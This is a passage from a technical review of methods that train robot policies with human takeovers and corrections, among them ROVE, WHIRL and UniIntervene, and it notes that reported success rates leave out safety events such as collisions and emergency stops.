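σ(Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, robot's current action))

where σ is the function in Cai and colleagues' loss. As the robot improves, the difference shrinks or becomes negative, and old corrections count for less. They never stop counting altogether. Success earns only 1, so the Q-values differ by about 1 at most, and the target stays between roughly 0.27 and 0.73.

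Tests on a simpler task, pressing a bell, suggest that comparing Q-values is not the main source of the gain. OHP-RL and a version with a constant target of 0.5 both succeeded every time, taking an average of 2.4 and 3.0 seconds respectively. A version with the same fixed weight in every state succeeded 76% of the time.

### Improving large pretrained policies

Many robots now start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model can already attempt a task, so the teacher's corrections fix its particular failures.

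Teegavarapu and colleagues tried this on a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. They kept the pretrained model fixed and trained a small policy to adjust its movements. With the bonus for corrections, the robot completed the task in 15 of 30 attempts. Without the bonus, it never did, even though the teacher took over more often during training (36 times, compared with 17). On a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the robot succeeded in seven attempts with the bonus and three without it, but there were only ten attempts each.

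RECAP, which Physical Intelligence published in 2025, changes the large model itself. It learns to estimate the value of each state from the robot's own attempts and the teacher's corrections. It then labels each short stretch of movement as better or worse, according to its advantage, and trains the model with the label as an extra input. When the robot works alone, the label is set to "better". The model can therefore learn from failed attempts without copying them. However, RECAP labels all of the teacher's corrections as better, whether or not they were.

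*ROVE* (2026), from the robotics division of the carmaker XPENG, gives evidence that this is risky on a humanoid. The teacher wears a headset and controls the robot's whole body, including both hands. When a supervisor sees trouble coming, the robot pauses while the teacher matches its pose as closely as possible. Even skilled teachers then hesitate, pull the hand back or fumble before making progress. A policy trained to copy these corrections with HG-DAgger did worse on both test tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated as the teachers had.

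RLIF would penalise the robot at the moment of takeover, but ROVE puts the penalty at the point where the teacher starts to make progress, so that the fumbling counts as part of the failure instead of the recovery. When the researchers moved the penalty back to the start of the takeover, success at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three attempts out of 20.

ROVE also estimates values optimistically, by giving more weight to outcomes that are better than expected. Suppose half of the recoveries from a state end with a return of −100 and half with −500. An ordinary average would be −300, but giving better outcomes nine times the weight of worse ones raises the estimate to −140. This is sensible if the bad outcomes came from clumsy teachers, because the robot can learn to do better. But if they came from chance, such as a grip that slips half the time, the estimate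 understates a risk that the robot cannot avoid.

Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. ROVE also did better on average than the researchers' version of RECAP, which counted all corrections after the fumbling stage as good. But the pause before each takeover is possible only because these tasks can be interrupted. When a humanoid is about to fall or drop something, the teacher has no time to match its pose.

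### Predicting what a person would stop

WHIRL, the method in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, estimates the probability that the teacher will be in control at the next step. It subtracts 0.4 times that probability from the score it uses to adjust the policy, so a 50% chance of a takeover lowers an action's score by 0.2. A 50% chance that the episode will end lowers the score by 0.5.

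WHIRL keeps this prediction out of the reward and the Q-values for much the same reason that Q-OIL keeps two estimates. Teachers take over partly out of habit or distraction. A penalty in the reward would spread backwards to every state from which the robot might reach a takeover, and the robot could learn to avoid harmless approaches. In WHIRL, a wrong prediction affects the choice of action in the current state but not the estimates of later reward.

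The teacher followed a stricter rule than in most of these experiments, taking over only when the hand was about to leave its permitted workspace, had dropped the object, or had lost its grip. The predictor therefore learned to predict something closer to danger than to slow progress. But one person supervised every run and knew which method was in use, and a bolder or more timid teacher would have produced different labels.

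WHIRL picked up a cube in 30 of 30 attempts, compared with 25 of 30 for a version without predictions. When the robot learned to pull open a drawer, humans controlled 1.8% of steps near the end of training, compared with 11.3% for the version without predictions. Removing only the takeover prediction slowed the fall in human control, so that prediction seems to help. On the drawer task, though, it briefly made things worse at the start, probably because the predictor had seen too few takeovers. An untrained hand is also most likely to do damage early in training.

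### Automating the supervisor

Deng and colleagues went further and let a program, UniIntervene, make most of the corrections. It predicts the result of the robot's current action, estimates its value, and checks whether the value has been rising as fast as it should. It then calculates a risk score by adding up the recent shortfalls, with older steps counting for less, and multiplying the total by 1 − V, where V is the present value. When the score is high enough, the program searches its memory for a similar past takeover and steers the robot towards a good state that followed it.

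Average success was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, and humans controlled 14.6% of steps instead of 34.3%, a 57% reduction. Each success rate is based on 20 attempts per task, so the reduction in human effort is the more reliable result.

The trigger detects a lack of progress, not danger. Deng and colleagues say it targets behaviour that is "not unsafe" but gets nowhere, and that people must still handle rare, unsafe failures. The factor 1 − V also makes the trigger less sensitive near the end of a task. For the same shortfall, the risk score is seven times as high when V is 0.3 as when it is 0.9. If a robot were holding a mug just short of the sink, V would be high and the trigger would offer little protection, even though the robot could still drop the mug.

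*UniIntervene++* replaces the fixed trigger with one that learns during training. At intervals, a scheduler gives control to the robot's policy, to a program that steers the robot back towards a demonstrated path, or to a hand-designed plan that uses the positions of the objects. It learns which choice earns the most reward, minus a penalty for help.

| Average over five tasks | Success after training | Steps under human control |
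|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL, which corrects the robot using one demonstration | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

Some form of help, nearly all of it automatic, controlled 56% of the robot's steps during this training. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers removed the hand-designed plan. Much of the human work had moved from watching the robot to programming it beforehand.

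The scheduler also withholds help for short periods to find out what the policy can do alone. It lengthens these periods after several good results and shortens them if the robot strays too far or someone has to stop it. This keeps a strong helper from hiding the policy's weaknesses, but it means deliberately leaving a partly trained policy in control.

### What the takeover figures leave out

These papers report success rates and, in most cases, how much human control the robot needed. Their main results don't include how often the robot hit or broke something or needed an emergency stop during training.

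In *UniIntervene++*, a human controlled the robot for 0.96% of steps in a 29-minute run for inserting a USB plug and 0.30% in a 131-minute run for moving a ring, or about 17 and 24 seconds. These percentages don't show how many times the human took over or how long each takeover lasted. The researchers say that takeovers happened mainly early on, when the policy might enter unsafe states, so those seconds may have been the most important of the run. The percentages also leave out any accidents that the human failed to prevent.

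Success rates can also hide a risk of damage. Iavorskaia and colleagues had a robot fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time, because forcing the lid could damage the parts. HIL-SERL inserted the lid every time, but in 16% of attempts it did not follow the required order. It was also the fastest method, at 2.0 seconds per success compared with 6.0 for Res-HIL. In Mo and colleagues' bell task, a policy trained without the preference signal tended to slide sideways near the bell, which risks tipping it over.

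Even where researchers recorded failures, they often counted different kinds together. In the final tests of WHIRL, an attempt failed if the robot ran out of time, dropped the object or left its workspace, so a robot that was too slow and one that dropped things could have the same score. A person stood by with an emergency stop, but the results don't include how often they used it.

Other safeguards make it even harder to tell what the takeovers prevented. Teegavarapu and colleagues' software kept the single arm inside a fixed box, and Mo and colleagues used a controller that lets the arm give way on contact. If there were few accidents, these measures may be much of the reason. A fair test would keep them the same for every method and count the harmful events that remained. Some of the equipment for this is already in place. Mo and colleagues' robot measures force and torque at its gripper,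 and the scheduler in *UniIntervene++* records a summary of the forces after each change of control. Counting the contacts above a safe force would require little more than setting a threshold.
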